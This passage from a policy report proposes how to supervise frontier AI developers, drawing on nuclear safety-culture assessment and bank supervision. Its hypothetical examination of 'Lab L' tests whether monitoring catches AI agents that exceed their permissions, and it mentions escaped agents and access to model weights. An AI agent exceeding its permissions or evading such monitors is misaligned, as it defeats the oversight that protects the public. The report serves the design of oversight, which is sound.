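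The owner, FirstEnergy, had seen signs of a leak for years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how staff cleaned boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which they had seldom needed to do before. Acid also clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. Managers treated the cleaning as routine maintenance and did not find the leak. Plant records from 2000 indicated that workers had cleaned the reactor lid, but they had not finished. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator.

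The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors based at the Davis-Besse plant, and they knew about the acid, the rust and the leakage. After a repair in 1999, the plant still lost 0.15 to 0.25 gallons of cooling water a minute from unidentified leaks, compared with about 0.06 before the trouble began. The legal limit was one gallon a minute, so the NRC did not pursue the increase. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one inspector a report with photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember it, and told GAO that such photographs would not have worried him at the time. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. Under the rating system the NRC adopted in 2000, the plant received only green ratings, the best available.

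The NRC also let the plant run longer than the agency had first wanted. In August 2001 it asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled in the spring. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but the agency agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. The agency estimated the added risk of core damage at about 1 in 18,500 a year, more than five times the level at which it generally refused license changes. Officials defended the decision by saying the risk would last only seven weeks.

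An NRC task force later concluded that FirstEnergy's managers had treated symptoms instead of causes, tolerated worn equipment and asked too few questions. Senior NRC officials endorsed all but two of its 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. None of the recommendations told the agency to assess a plant's safety culture. GAO urged the NRC to look for early signs of decline, but the NRC replied that this would mean getting involved in management. GAO answered that a plant may already be unsafe by the time a poor culture produces clear violations.

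The NRC partly changed its position in 2006, when it revised its inspections and performance reviews to detect weaknesses in safety culture, according to its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. By then, a two-year shutdown of Davis-Besse had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

### How the NRC judges a plant's culture

The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviors that result when leaders and staff commit to putting safety above competing goals. It lists nine traits of a good one:

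- leaders who show their commitment to safety in what they decide
- prompt finding and fixing of problems
- personal responsibility for safety
- work processes that maintain safety
- continuous learning
- freedom to raise concerns without retaliation
- communication that keeps its focus on safety
- trust and respect
- a questioning attitude

The statement is not an enforceable rule. The NRC did not write the traits for inspectors to use, and promised that it "will not monitor or trend values." In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) mocked the agency for calling a positive culture "swell" without requiring one.

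In practice, the NRC infers problems in a plant's safety culture from breaches of rules it can enforce. Suppose an inspector finds that a worker did maintenance without an approved work order. The inspector records the breach as a finding and may also tag it with an underlying cause, such as poor control of work. These tags cover human performance, how a plant finds and fixes problems, and whether employees feel free to speak up. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes the rules in force in 2011. In the first two areas, four findings with the same tag within 12 months made a "theme." If the NRC also doubted that the plant was dealing with the theme, it declared a "substantive cross-cutting issue."

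This method can reveal a pattern in small breaches, but inspectors can tag only the breaches they find. The leak at Davis-Besse stayed under the legal limit for years.

A full assessment of safety culture usually follows a decline in a plant's performance. Under the 2006 changes, the NRC can ask a plant with declining ratings to arrange an independent assessment. It expects the worst-rated plants still in operation to have outsiders do the assessment, and it sends its own team to check the outsiders' work. It may also request an assessment when a cross-cutting issue persists.

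Assessors combine several methods because each has a weakness. Surveys reach many people but seldom explain their answers. Interviews and focus groups supply the reasons, though employees may be careful about what they say. Observers can watch how people in a meeting treat someone who brings bad news, but people behave better with a visitor in the room. Documents show what the plant did about past problems, but they can be wrong, as they were at Davis-Besse.

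The results also depend on whom the assessors ask. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always rated the culture higher than the people doing the work. The wording of questions can mislead too. When the US Department of Energy (DOE, 2020) asked staff of one contractor what safety culture meant to them, most talked about worker safety rather than nuclear or radiological hazards.

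Other countries put more of this into binding rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2016 standard on leadership and management requires senior managers to regularly commission assessments of their organization's culture, though it binds plants only where a country adopts it. Every British nuclear site license requires the operator to keep enough competent staff and to control any reorganization that could affect safety. The regulator can therefore object to cuts in a safety team without proving that the culture is bad.

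An AI license could borrow Britain's condition. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable future systems, in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Under a condition like Britain's, OpenAI would have had to show who would take over the team's work before disbanding it.

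### Whether culture surveys predict anything

Investigators often blame culture after an accident. For example, the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) calls the lack of a strong safety culture an important contributing factor in that disaster. Such findings cannot show how many plants had a similar culture but no accident. Learning that requires a survey of both good and bad plants.

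Morrow and colleagues analyzed a survey from the summer of 2010, in which 2,876 people at 63 sites, 97% of the operating US nuclear plants, responded to 60 statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals." They then compared each site's average score with its performance in 2010 and 2011. A negative correlation in the table means that sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems.

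| Measure | Correlation, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Findings tagged with a cross-cutting cause | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
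| Worker accident rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. But the correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.27 means that survey scores account for about 7% of the variation in the next year's unplanned shutdowns, so a regulator who used the survey to identify the plants with the most shutdowns would often be wrong.

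The 2010 figures are hard to interpret because the survey ran from June to August, while the performance data covered the whole year. Employees may have given low scores because their reactor had already shut down several times. The 2011 figures avoid this problem, but a plant with old equipment might do badly in both years, and the researchers did not adjust the 2011 results for performance in 2010. They say the study cannot show cause and effect. Some of their measures also depend on inspectors' opinions of the plant, which could reflect the same reputation that employees had in mind. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's safety body.

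Statements about the respondent's own duty, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns," averaged 6.54 out of 7 and predicted little, because nearly everyone claims to be responsible. Statements about whether colleagues reported problems promptly were much better predictors, especially of how many concerns employees would take to the NRC. Anyone who writes a survey for an AI company should take this difference into account.

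A later study gives only limited support. In *Interpretive Guide to “Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance”*, King and Hammond (2023) describe how they and two colleagues compared surveys from 2017 and 2020 with 29 performance indicators at one nuclear-cleanup contractor. Higher survey scores were associated with better handling of safety concerns, among other things, but King and Hammond warn that efforts to improve culture may make the work environment worse in other respects. Two surveys at a single company can't separate the effect of culture from other changes over those three years. Two of the four researchers worked for the organization that designed the survey, and ORAU's *Organizational & Safety Culture Evaluations* advertises such assessments for sale.

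Nobody appears to have published a comparable study from inside a frontier AI laboratory. The public evidence consists mostly of resignation statements, leaks and court testimony, which come disproportionately from people with a grievance.

### Signs to look for at an AI developer

Four of the NRC's traits carry over easily, because they leave traces in ordinary company records.

| Trait | What assessors could check | Innocent explanation to rule out |
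|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing problems | How long concerns stayed open, and whether the repair worked | Some concerns turn out to be mistaken |
| Leaders' decisions | Evaluations that managers shortened or skipped before a launch | Better tools made the tests faster |
| Freedom to raise concerns | Departures from safety teams, with private exit interviews | People left for more money or to start a company |
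| Questioning attitude | What staff did in the days after a result they could not explain | Someone had already found the cause elsewhere |

The second row describes a real dispute. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. An assessor could settle this by comparing the planned tests with the completed ones. For the fourth row, an assessor would want to know why OpenAI restarted its hacking tests so soon after the server crash of July 2026.

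Other traits apply less well to AI developers. "Work processes" depends on settled procedures for dangerous work, which these companies are still working out. Respect among colleagues is desirable, but a licensing office has no good way to judge it and little reason to do so.

Counts of these events can be hard to interpret. *Proposed Safety Culture Measures and Monitoring* (2020), by EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, notes that a broken user interface can stop employees from raising issues. A fall in reported concerns might therefore mean that the company is safer, that its staff are afraid, or that the form doesn't work. The paper recommends starting with data a site already collects. This suits AI developers because much of their work takes place in code reviews, chat messages and test logs, which gives them better records of how a warning moved through the company than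 Davis-Besse had.

A small assessment of Lab L, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, might take five people four weeks. They would survey 300 technical employees chosen by the office and ask about events, with questions such as "In the past six months, did you see a test stopped early? What happened next?" They would interview 40 people, including some who had recently left, and sit in on two meetings about whether to release a model. They would themselves pick ten anomalies from the logs, so that L could not offer only those it had handled well.

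The assessors' most useful check would probably be to draw 30 safety concerns at random from those the developer had marked as resolved, and test whether it had resolved them. Suppose it had closed nine of the 30 without fixing anything. The true share across the company could then be anywhere from about 17% to 48% (95% confidence interval), which is too wide a range for ranking the developer against its competitors. The result would still justify looking further, and if six of the nine came from one product team, the assessors would know where to start. A finding such as "this team closes security reports without retesting" is also more useful than a culture score of 3.4 out of 5, because the developer can act on it and the licensing office can check it again.

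### Objections and replies

There are too few developers for the office to validate its survey as Morrow and colleagues did. With 63 plants, a correlation of 0.25 is statistically significant by the usual standard, but with six developers it would have to exceed 0.81. Even the nuclear industry has no agreed score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. The office should therefore compare teams within a company, and each company with its own past, and use the results to help decide where examiners should look. It should not refuse a license because of a survey score.

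Comparing surveys over time is harder when staff change quickly. If a developer doubles in size in a year, at least half of the people in the second survey were not there for the first. Assessors can report newcomers' answers separately, which would also show what habits the company is teaching its recruits.

Employees may coach each other before interviews, and a general question such as "Do you feel free to speak up?" is easy to rehearse. A false account of a specific incident is harder to prepare when the assessor already has the messages and test log. Coaching by managers would itself be worth reporting.

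A deeper difficulty is that frontier laboratories have no agreed standard of safe practice. Assessors could mistake an unfamiliar method for carelessness, or approve a conventional one that does not work. But some failures are recognizable without a complete theory of the technology. An outsider who knew nothing about boric acid could have asked why staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant kept cleaning the same coolers. Assessors can likewise ask whether a developer kept its commitments and tried to explain unexpected results. They would still need technical experts, since the inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the rust but did not understand what it meant.

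A regulator's own safety culture can also fail. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), the NRC has repeatedly intervened to improve the culture at nuclear plants, while surveys found that many NRC employees feared reprisal. An inspector who is afraid to contradict a favorable rating can't assess a firm reliably, so the AI office should let outsiders assess its culture with the methods it uses on developers.

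Finally, an official who judges "attitudes" could end up penalizing opinions. AI researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is, and an office might mark a company down because its employees hold the unpopular view. The danger is greater if the government already dislikes the company, as the Pentagon's memo about Anthropic's dealings with the press suggests. An AI statute could usefully include the NRC's promise not to monitor values, and ban the collection of named employees' views about AI risk or politics. The office needs to know only what employees did, since a researcher who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely may still report every strange result, and one who worries about it constantly may keep quiet to protect a launch.

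## Continuous supervision and confidential access

An assessment of safety culture describes a company as it was when the assessors visited, and frontier developers change quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that they update their models' weights almost weekly, and gives this as one reason to prefer rules for the firm over rules for the model. A licensing office that visited once a year would find a different system each time.

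Banks and nuclear plants can also become dangerous between annual visits, so their regulators supervise them continuously. Supervision combines access to information with discretion over what to request and what to order. Regulators need the power to give orders so that they can stop a company from making a mistake, and they need to see more than published reports because they would otherwise often give the wrong orders.

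### The case for supervising AI developers

Peter Wills (2025) argues for this approach in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. He would let supervisors prohibit, delay or reverse the deployment of a frontier model, or order changes to it. He also expects supervision to build expertise inside government, as it does in finance, and so help officials write better rules later.

Supervision is also harder to game than a fixed reporting duty. If the law requires the results of a particular test, a developer can keep adjusting its model until it passes. A supervisor can ask for a different test, or for the results the developer left out. Supervision also suits fast-moving internal work, since a company may use a dangerous model in its own research for months before there is a release to review.

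Continuous supervision is expensive. It makes sense only where an accident could do great damage and the firms are few enough for officials to know each one well. Frontier AI meets the second condition for now, because only a handful of American companies build the most capable models. If training becomes much cheaper and more companies can build them, the office will have to reserve its closest supervision for the largest firms.

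The comparison with banks and reactors is imperfect because nobody has an agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is, whereas bank examiners can measure capital and nuclear inspectors can estimate the probability of core damage. Officials therefore need more discretion in AI, with less guidance on how to use it. Wills also warns that supervisors' access gives thieves another way to reach confidential material, and that politicians may give the office unrelated duties, such as policing discrimination. The statute can limit the office to severe harms and leave other harms to the agencies that already handle them.

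### The supervisory year at a large bank

The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies of the largest US banks through a program called LISCC. In December 2025 it released the program's staff manual (Federal Reserve, 2025), which gives an unusually detailed account of how supervisors work. The text dates from April 2025, before the Fed adopted new principles for supervision, and PwC's *Our Take* (2025) describes its practical value as limited until the Fed updates it.

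Each bank has its own team of supervisors. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) used internal staffing data to describe the New York Fed's teams for 12 large financial companies. In 2014 a team had between 8 and 21 people, with an average of 12. An average of nine specialists in subjects such as credit or liquidity also worked on each company. Before 2011 these specialists moved between companies, project by project. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed assigned more of them to a single firm so that they would understand how its risks related to its business.

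According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), supervisors plan their reviews of each bank at the start of the year. Some reviews are mandatory. Supervisors choose the others because a subject worries them, something has gone wrong at the bank or a competitor, or nobody has looked at the subject recently. A committee approves the plans for all the banks together, and supervisors can change them during the year.

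Most of the work is monitoring. The team can request any report or data the bank produces. It receives some reports every day, and pays special attention to those written for managers and directors, because they show what the people in charge knew. Team members also meet regularly with managers and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, since different answers may mean the bank has a problem. Eisenbach and colleagues note that the volume of reports makes a thorough review difficult, so supervisors mainly look for changes.

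When monitoring raises a question, the team may open an examination, which is a planned inquiry into one part of the bank that ends in findings the bank must answer. The manual recommends examining a single bank when the standards are already clear, the work requires detailed knowledge of that bank, or the problem is urgent. In a "horizontal" review, examiners ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers. One team can visit every bank, which helps when supervisors know little about a subject, or each bank's supervisory team can work from a shared list of questions.

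In 2014, New York Fed staff who supervised its largest firms spent about 13% of their time on examinations of single firms and about 16% on horizontal reviews. Another 11% went to intensive but less formal inquiries, which teams often preferred because they could start sooner. The remaining 60% went to routine monitoring and other activities, some of them unrelated to supervision.

The examiners write up their conclusions, and more senior officials review them. The Federal Reserve requires staff to record serious disagreements and report them to managers. The bank then gets a letter that may contain "matters requiring attention" or, for more serious problems, "matters requiring immediate attention." Supervisors track the bank's fixes and can hold a short examination to check them before closing a finding.

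The supervisory year ends with a rating. About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, up from around 60% in 2025 and less than 40% in 2024, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. Ratings improved because a new framework lets a bank count as well managed despite a less severe deficiency in one of three areas. The Fed adopted the change by six votes to one. Governor Michael Barr, who voted against it, said it would weaken oversight and make the banking system more vulnerable, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Updates to Its Large Financial Institutions (LFI) Supervisory Ratings*.

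The Fed is also reviewing its open findings on safety and soundness. It will downgrade or close those that do not fit its new principles, according to its *Supervisory Developments*. The old ratings may have been too harsh on trivial faults, or the new ones may be too lenient on serious ones, but the percentages cannot show which. An AI office that changes its criteria should rate firms for the previous year under both the old and new criteria, so that the change does not look like an improvement in safety.

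### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC began stationing its own inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and normally keeps at least two at each site. Federal rules give these resident inspectors the same immediate access as the plant's regular employees and forbid the plant from warning staff that an inspector is coming. Residents visit the control room, read newly reported problems and watch maintenance and tests. They can notice a leak or an exhausted operator that would not appear in any report.

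The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse were on site and saw the rust, but did not understand what it meant. Bank supervisors have been spending less time on site. The New York Fed's teams for its largest firms spent roughly 90% of their hours at the firms in the decade before 2014, but about 55% in 2014. Eisenbach and colleagues say the share fell because remote access to banks' systems had become easier, and because the Fed wanted its staff to share information and stay independent.

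AI supervisors would be more like the bank teams, because they could read most of a developer's logs remotely. They would still need a room at the developer to test the model and talk privately with employees. They should do the rest of their work in the licensing office, where colleagues who know the other developers can challenge their conclusions.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Supervisors learn things that a firm would never publish. US banking agencies treat examination reports, ratings and supervisory letters as confidential supervisory information. This material belongs to the agency, so a bank generally cannot publish its own rating. Records that a bank makes for its own use and keeps in its files do not become confidential just because an examiner has read them. A bank also keeps its attorney-client privilege when it shows a legal memo to its supervisor.

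Firms are more willing to admit problems in confidence. A bank that publicly admitted it was short of cash might start the run it feared. An AI developer that publicly described a hole in its monitoring would show attackers where to look. Both would also worry about shareholder lawsuits.

Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge the supervisors. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, information about supervision is often limited because it relies on banks' confidential data and because many supervisory actions are secret. *Measuring supervision*, a presentation by the New York Fed economist Lucca, calls supervision "somewhat opaque." The public learned that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings only after the bank failed in 2023.

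This drawback could be greater in AI. Bank depositors have insurance and can move their money, but people whom an escaped agent or a model-designed weapon might harm have no comparable protection. The office could publish the number and type of findings across all developers each year, and release older examination reports after removing details that would help an attacker. A developer should never be able to hide a dangerous fault from customers on the grounds that an examiner found it.

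### What AI supervisors would need to see

Supervisors should be able to see any evidence the developer's safety staff rely on, and sometimes evidence those staff never received. These two kinds of access carry different risks.

| Access | What it could reveal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation records, including abandoned tests | Whether managers knew of a bad result before a release | A leak would show attackers what the model can do |
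| Incident logs | Whether the developer finds problems late or reports them late | Employees may stop writing down doubtful cases |
| Internal-use decisions | Who gave an agent its permissions, and on what evidence | A competitor could learn of unreleased products |
| Monitoring data, including agents' written reasoning | Whether anyone acts on the warnings | Examiners could see customers' private messages |
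| Private interviews with staff | What the records leave out | Managers may try to punish whoever talked |
| The model, including a version that does not refuse requests | Whether the developer's tests understate the danger | Someone could steal or misuse it |

Supervisors should test models on the developer's premises, using its secured computers, and never take away a copy of the weights. They should receive customer data with names removed unless they have a specific reason to identify someone. They would seldom need to see a developer's training algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets, but they might need to know who has access to them.

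The office would also be a target for hackers. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that hackers had gained access to emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. An AI office would hold descriptions of every major developer's weaknesses, so it should meet the security standard it sets for developers holding comparable information. It should also leave most records with the developers and read them there. Storing each developer's information separately would limit the damage from any one theft, though it would slow horizontal reviews.

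### An examination of internal deployment

Suppose Lab L, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, sends its supervisors a weekly count of the AI agents working on its internal systems. In February the count rises from 40 to 600. The lead examiner asks L's head of security about the increase at their regular meeting, gets a vague answer, and decides to examine how L controls its agents.

The request letter goes out on 1 March. It names the five examiners and states that they will assess whether L can detect and stop an agent that exceeds its permissions. It asks L to provide, by 10 March, its approvals for internal deployment, each agent's permissions, the monitoring system's alerts for February, and the latest board report. According to the board report, the monitoring system catches 82% of violations in tests.

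The examiners arrive on 15 March. They interview the safety officer, the head of research and an engineer separately, and each gives a different answer when asked who can let an agent into the servers that hold model weights.

They then test the monitoring. Over two weeks, agents under their control attempt 50 harmless violations, such as opening a file they have no permission to read. The system flags 41 of them, which matches the figure in the board's report, but L's staff look at only 12 of those alerts within a day. Including the nine that the system missed, 38 of the 50 violations go unnoticed by staff for at least a day. The board's figure doesn't reveal this problem because it counts the violations the system flags, whether or not anyone reviews the alerts.

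L objects that most alerts are false alarms. The examiners find that the system raised about 9,000 alerts in February for six people to read, or roughly 54 per person per day. L's objection is reasonable, so ordering L to read every alert would be a poor remedy.

The findings letter of 10 April instead requires that a person review each serious alert within four hours or that the system suspend the agent automatically. L can hire more reviewers, improve the alerts or run fewer agents. It must also name one person who approves access to the weights. Until it meets both requirements, it may run no more than 100 agents.

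On 10 May L reports that it has finished. Ten days later the examiners attempt 50 new violations without warning the monitoring staff. The system flags 46, and each time L reviews the alert or suspends the agent within four hours. The engineer and both executives now name the same person when examiners ask about access to the weights. A senior official who did not take part in the examination closes the findings, and the team adds the four missed violations to its plan for the next quarter.

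This took 80 days from the request letter to the closed findings. The ordinary timetable in the Fed's manual would be much slower. Officials must review the scope at least 50 days before an examination starts, the bank gets at least 30 days' notice, and the findings letter may come up to 60 days after the work ends. A four-week examination could take 138 days from scope review to findings letter. The manual also allows a faster version, in which three to five examiners can begin with an email and do little or no transaction testing.

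Even that version may be too slow for an AI emergency. In July 2026, only a week separated the server crash at OpenAI from the start of the attack on Hugging Face. In a case like that, supervisors should get the logs on the day they ask and send the formal letter later.

After examining L, the office could run the same 50 attempts at every developer. One team should visit them all, because nobody yet knows what good monitoring looks like and comparing developers would help to define it. The office could then tell each developer how it compared with the others, without naming them.

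### Verification organizations and embedded evaluators

Congress may prefer to leave this work to private bodies. Under Ball's proposal, developers could voluntarily join a scheme run by private certifiers, which the government would authorize and oversee, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among certifiers could produce better methods than a single agency would find, but it could also tempt certifiers to attract developers by being lenient. The proposal includes safeguards against this.

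The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an independent verification organization could see unredacted records, question staff and use the developer's systems, as far as reasonably required for its assessment. It would assess internal use as well as releases. The developer could set security rules for this access, but the organization would have to describe any significant limits on it in its report.

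The organization would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not bargain over the wording of a finished report before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the organization what it planned to do about the recommendations, and the organization would have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. If the organization decided that new information undermined an earlier conclusion, it would have to report again within seven days. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

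If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This duty would not have applied to L's unread alerts, which were a serious weakness but probably not an imminent catastrophe. In such a case, the verification section itself requires the developer to describe its plans but not to carry out the recommendations, although later regulations might. Under that section, the developer could meet every deadline, receive an unfavorable opinion and continue without making the recommended changes.

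The developer would choose and retain its verification organization, which presumably means paying it. The bill forbids developers from making their yearly compliance auditors' pay depend on the results, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verification organizations to the Under Secretary. An organization could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives it a reason to be strict, but the bill also protects organizations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, and with so few very large developers, losing one client could cost an organization much of its income.

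Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither pledge is legally binding, but the outline Amodei published in November would put such access into law. Both companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord. These auditors would not by themselves fulfill the September pledges, because reviewing a company's controls is a different job from evaluating the company from inside every day.

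| | State supervisor | Verification organization | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The licensing office | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, unless a law says otherwise |
| Access | Any information the office asks for | What the assessment reasonably requires | What the developer agrees to |
| Who hears of a problem | The office and the developer | The government and the developer | Depends on the agreement |
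| If the developer does nothing | The office can restrict or revoke the license | The organization can report it, but cannot order repairs | The evaluator can object or leave |

The private options could start sooner and might attract better technical staff, and a licensing office could use both. The office should choose the assessor, collect the fee from the developer and pass it on. It should also receive the evaluator's raw notes on request. Otherwise, a developer could replace the person who best understood its weaknesses.

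### Evidence that supervision reduces risk

Comparing closely supervised banks with others is misleading because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already risky. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) avoid this problem by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. According to records of their hours, supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each of the 12 districts, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A medium-sized bank that is among the five largest in its district therefore tends to get more attention than a similar bank that ranks much lower in another district.

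The study matched top-ranked banks with similar banks elsewhere. The banks with more supervision made less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning lower profits. This is good evidence that additional supervision can reduce risk at a modest cost, but a district's leading bank may also differ from its match in unmeasured ways, such as its importance to local businesses. The results are less informative about the very largest banks, which have few suitable matches.

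Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden weakening of supervision in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and several nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Many staff did not follow, and the office carried out fewer examinations. The associations it supervised then took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere. The office did not move because those associations were becoming riskier, so this is stronger evidence that weaker supervision caused the increase in risk. However, Texas also had a property boom and crash in those years, and the comparison cannot fully remove their influence.

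Both studies measure ordinary financial risk, which produces bad loans every year. Supervisors of frontier AI would be trying to prevent events that may never have happened before, and would not have thousands of past losses to learn from. The research supports giving examiners enough time to look closely, but it cannot show how many AI incidents they would prevent.

### Staff and fees

As a rough guide to staffing an AI office, the New York Fed had about 20 supervisors, including risk specialists, for each of its 12 largest firms in 2014. At that rate, six AI developers would need about 120 people. Another 60 could run horizontal reviews, protect the office's own systems and handle legal work. If each of the 180 cost $500,000 a year, including salary, equipment and computing, the annual budget would be $90 million, or $15 million per developer.

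The largest developers could easily pay this fee. The spending threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier works out to about $3.3 billion a year, and the fee would be less than 0.5% of that. Banks already fund the OCC through assessments, and the nuclear industry funds most of the NRC's budget.

The FRONTIER Act's July text provides much less. Its fees would cover only the cost of registering large developers, and it gives the new Under Secretary's office no budget and no special power to hire experts. An earlier draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's existing AI testing center and let it pay technical specialists above the normal federal scale.

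Hiring may be harder than raising money, because the people best able to examine a frontier developer can usually earn far more by working for one. The office could borrow specialists from national laboratories and universities for individual examinations, and keep its permanent staff for work that depends on knowing a company over several years. It should set fees by a public formula based on each developer's spending. If six developers paid equal shares and one left the industry, the office would lose a sixth of its income, so it would need a reserve to avoid cutting supervision of the other five.

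## Corrective powers, leniency and capture

Lab L fixed its monitoring within two months because examiners had limited the number of agents it could run until it did. Other developers will miss deadlines, dispute the evidence or promise repairs they never make, and the office will then have to decide how severe a measure to use. Bank supervisors have many measures to choose from, and some of their costliest failures came from choosing a mild one or waiting too long.

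### From a private finding to revocation

| Measure | A case from banking | A version for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Private finding | Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open when it failed | Review serious alerts within four hours |
| Public order | The OCC ordered JPMorgan to repair its risk controls in 2013, after a trading loss | A published list of repairs, with dates |
| Fine | The OCC fined Citibank $400 million in 2020 for poor risk management | A penalty that grows each day |
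| Growth limit | The Federal Reserve held Wells Fargo's assets near $1.95 trillion from 2018 to 2025 | A cap on agents or computing |
| Removal of an executive | The OCC banned Wells Fargo's former chief executive from banking in 2020 | A new head of security |
| Suspension of one activity | India's central bank stopped Kotak Mahindra Bank from issuing new credit cards for ten months because of weak technology controls | No new frontier training, while existing models stay available |
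| Revocation | New York threatened Standard Chartered's license in 2012 and settled eight days later for $340 million | No frontier work at all |

The ranking is approximate, since a large company may mind a small fine less than a public order that worries its customers. Growth limits look especially useful for AI. Wells Fargo's customers kept their accounts while the bank lost growth because it was slow to fix its problems. The bank tolerated the limit for seven years, but an AI developer that could not add computing power might fall behind its competitors within months.

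Revoking a license is the harshest measure and the least credible threat. In 2002 Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, stopped auditing public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Officials have been wary of closing large firms since then. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money in October 2024, the OCC capped the assets of its US banks at $434 billion but let them keep their charters.

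Revoking a frontier developer's license, like refusing one, would cut off its customers, so its managers might doubt that the office would do it. Suppose revocation would cost the company $500 billion, but the managers see only a 1% chance of it. Their expected loss is then $5 billion. A ban on new training that would cost $10 billion is a stronger threat if they think it 60% likely, because the expected loss is $6 billion.

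New York's threat against Standard Chartered was believable because the state could close the bank's New York branch without closing the bank. An AI license could work similarly if it granted separate permissions to train new models, run agents internally and sell access. The office could then withdraw either of the first two while customers kept the service they already use.

### Emergency and corrective orders in Congress

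An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act suspends a single activity. Under the July text, which the Office of Rep. Trahan posted as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce begins with a provisional order. Before issuing it, he must give the lab notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. If he serves an order on Lab L on 1 March, L has until 11 March to request a hearing, and he must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order by then, based on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it if he makes a new finding.

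At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. In federal contracting rules, that phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, so if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, L may never get a ruling on whether the Secretary was right. A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but suing does not suspend the order.

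This procedure keeps a judge from restoring access to a dangerous model before officials have gathered their evidence. But it would give a developer little protection against a short shutdown, such as the 18-day one Anthropic suffered in June. The 72-hour limit in ARI's blueprint is safer for developers. The bill does bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could still cite another reason, such as use by a foreign military.

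Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day. A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it could afford the penalty. Prison is probably a stronger deterrent, since anyone who willfully violates an order could serve up to ten years.

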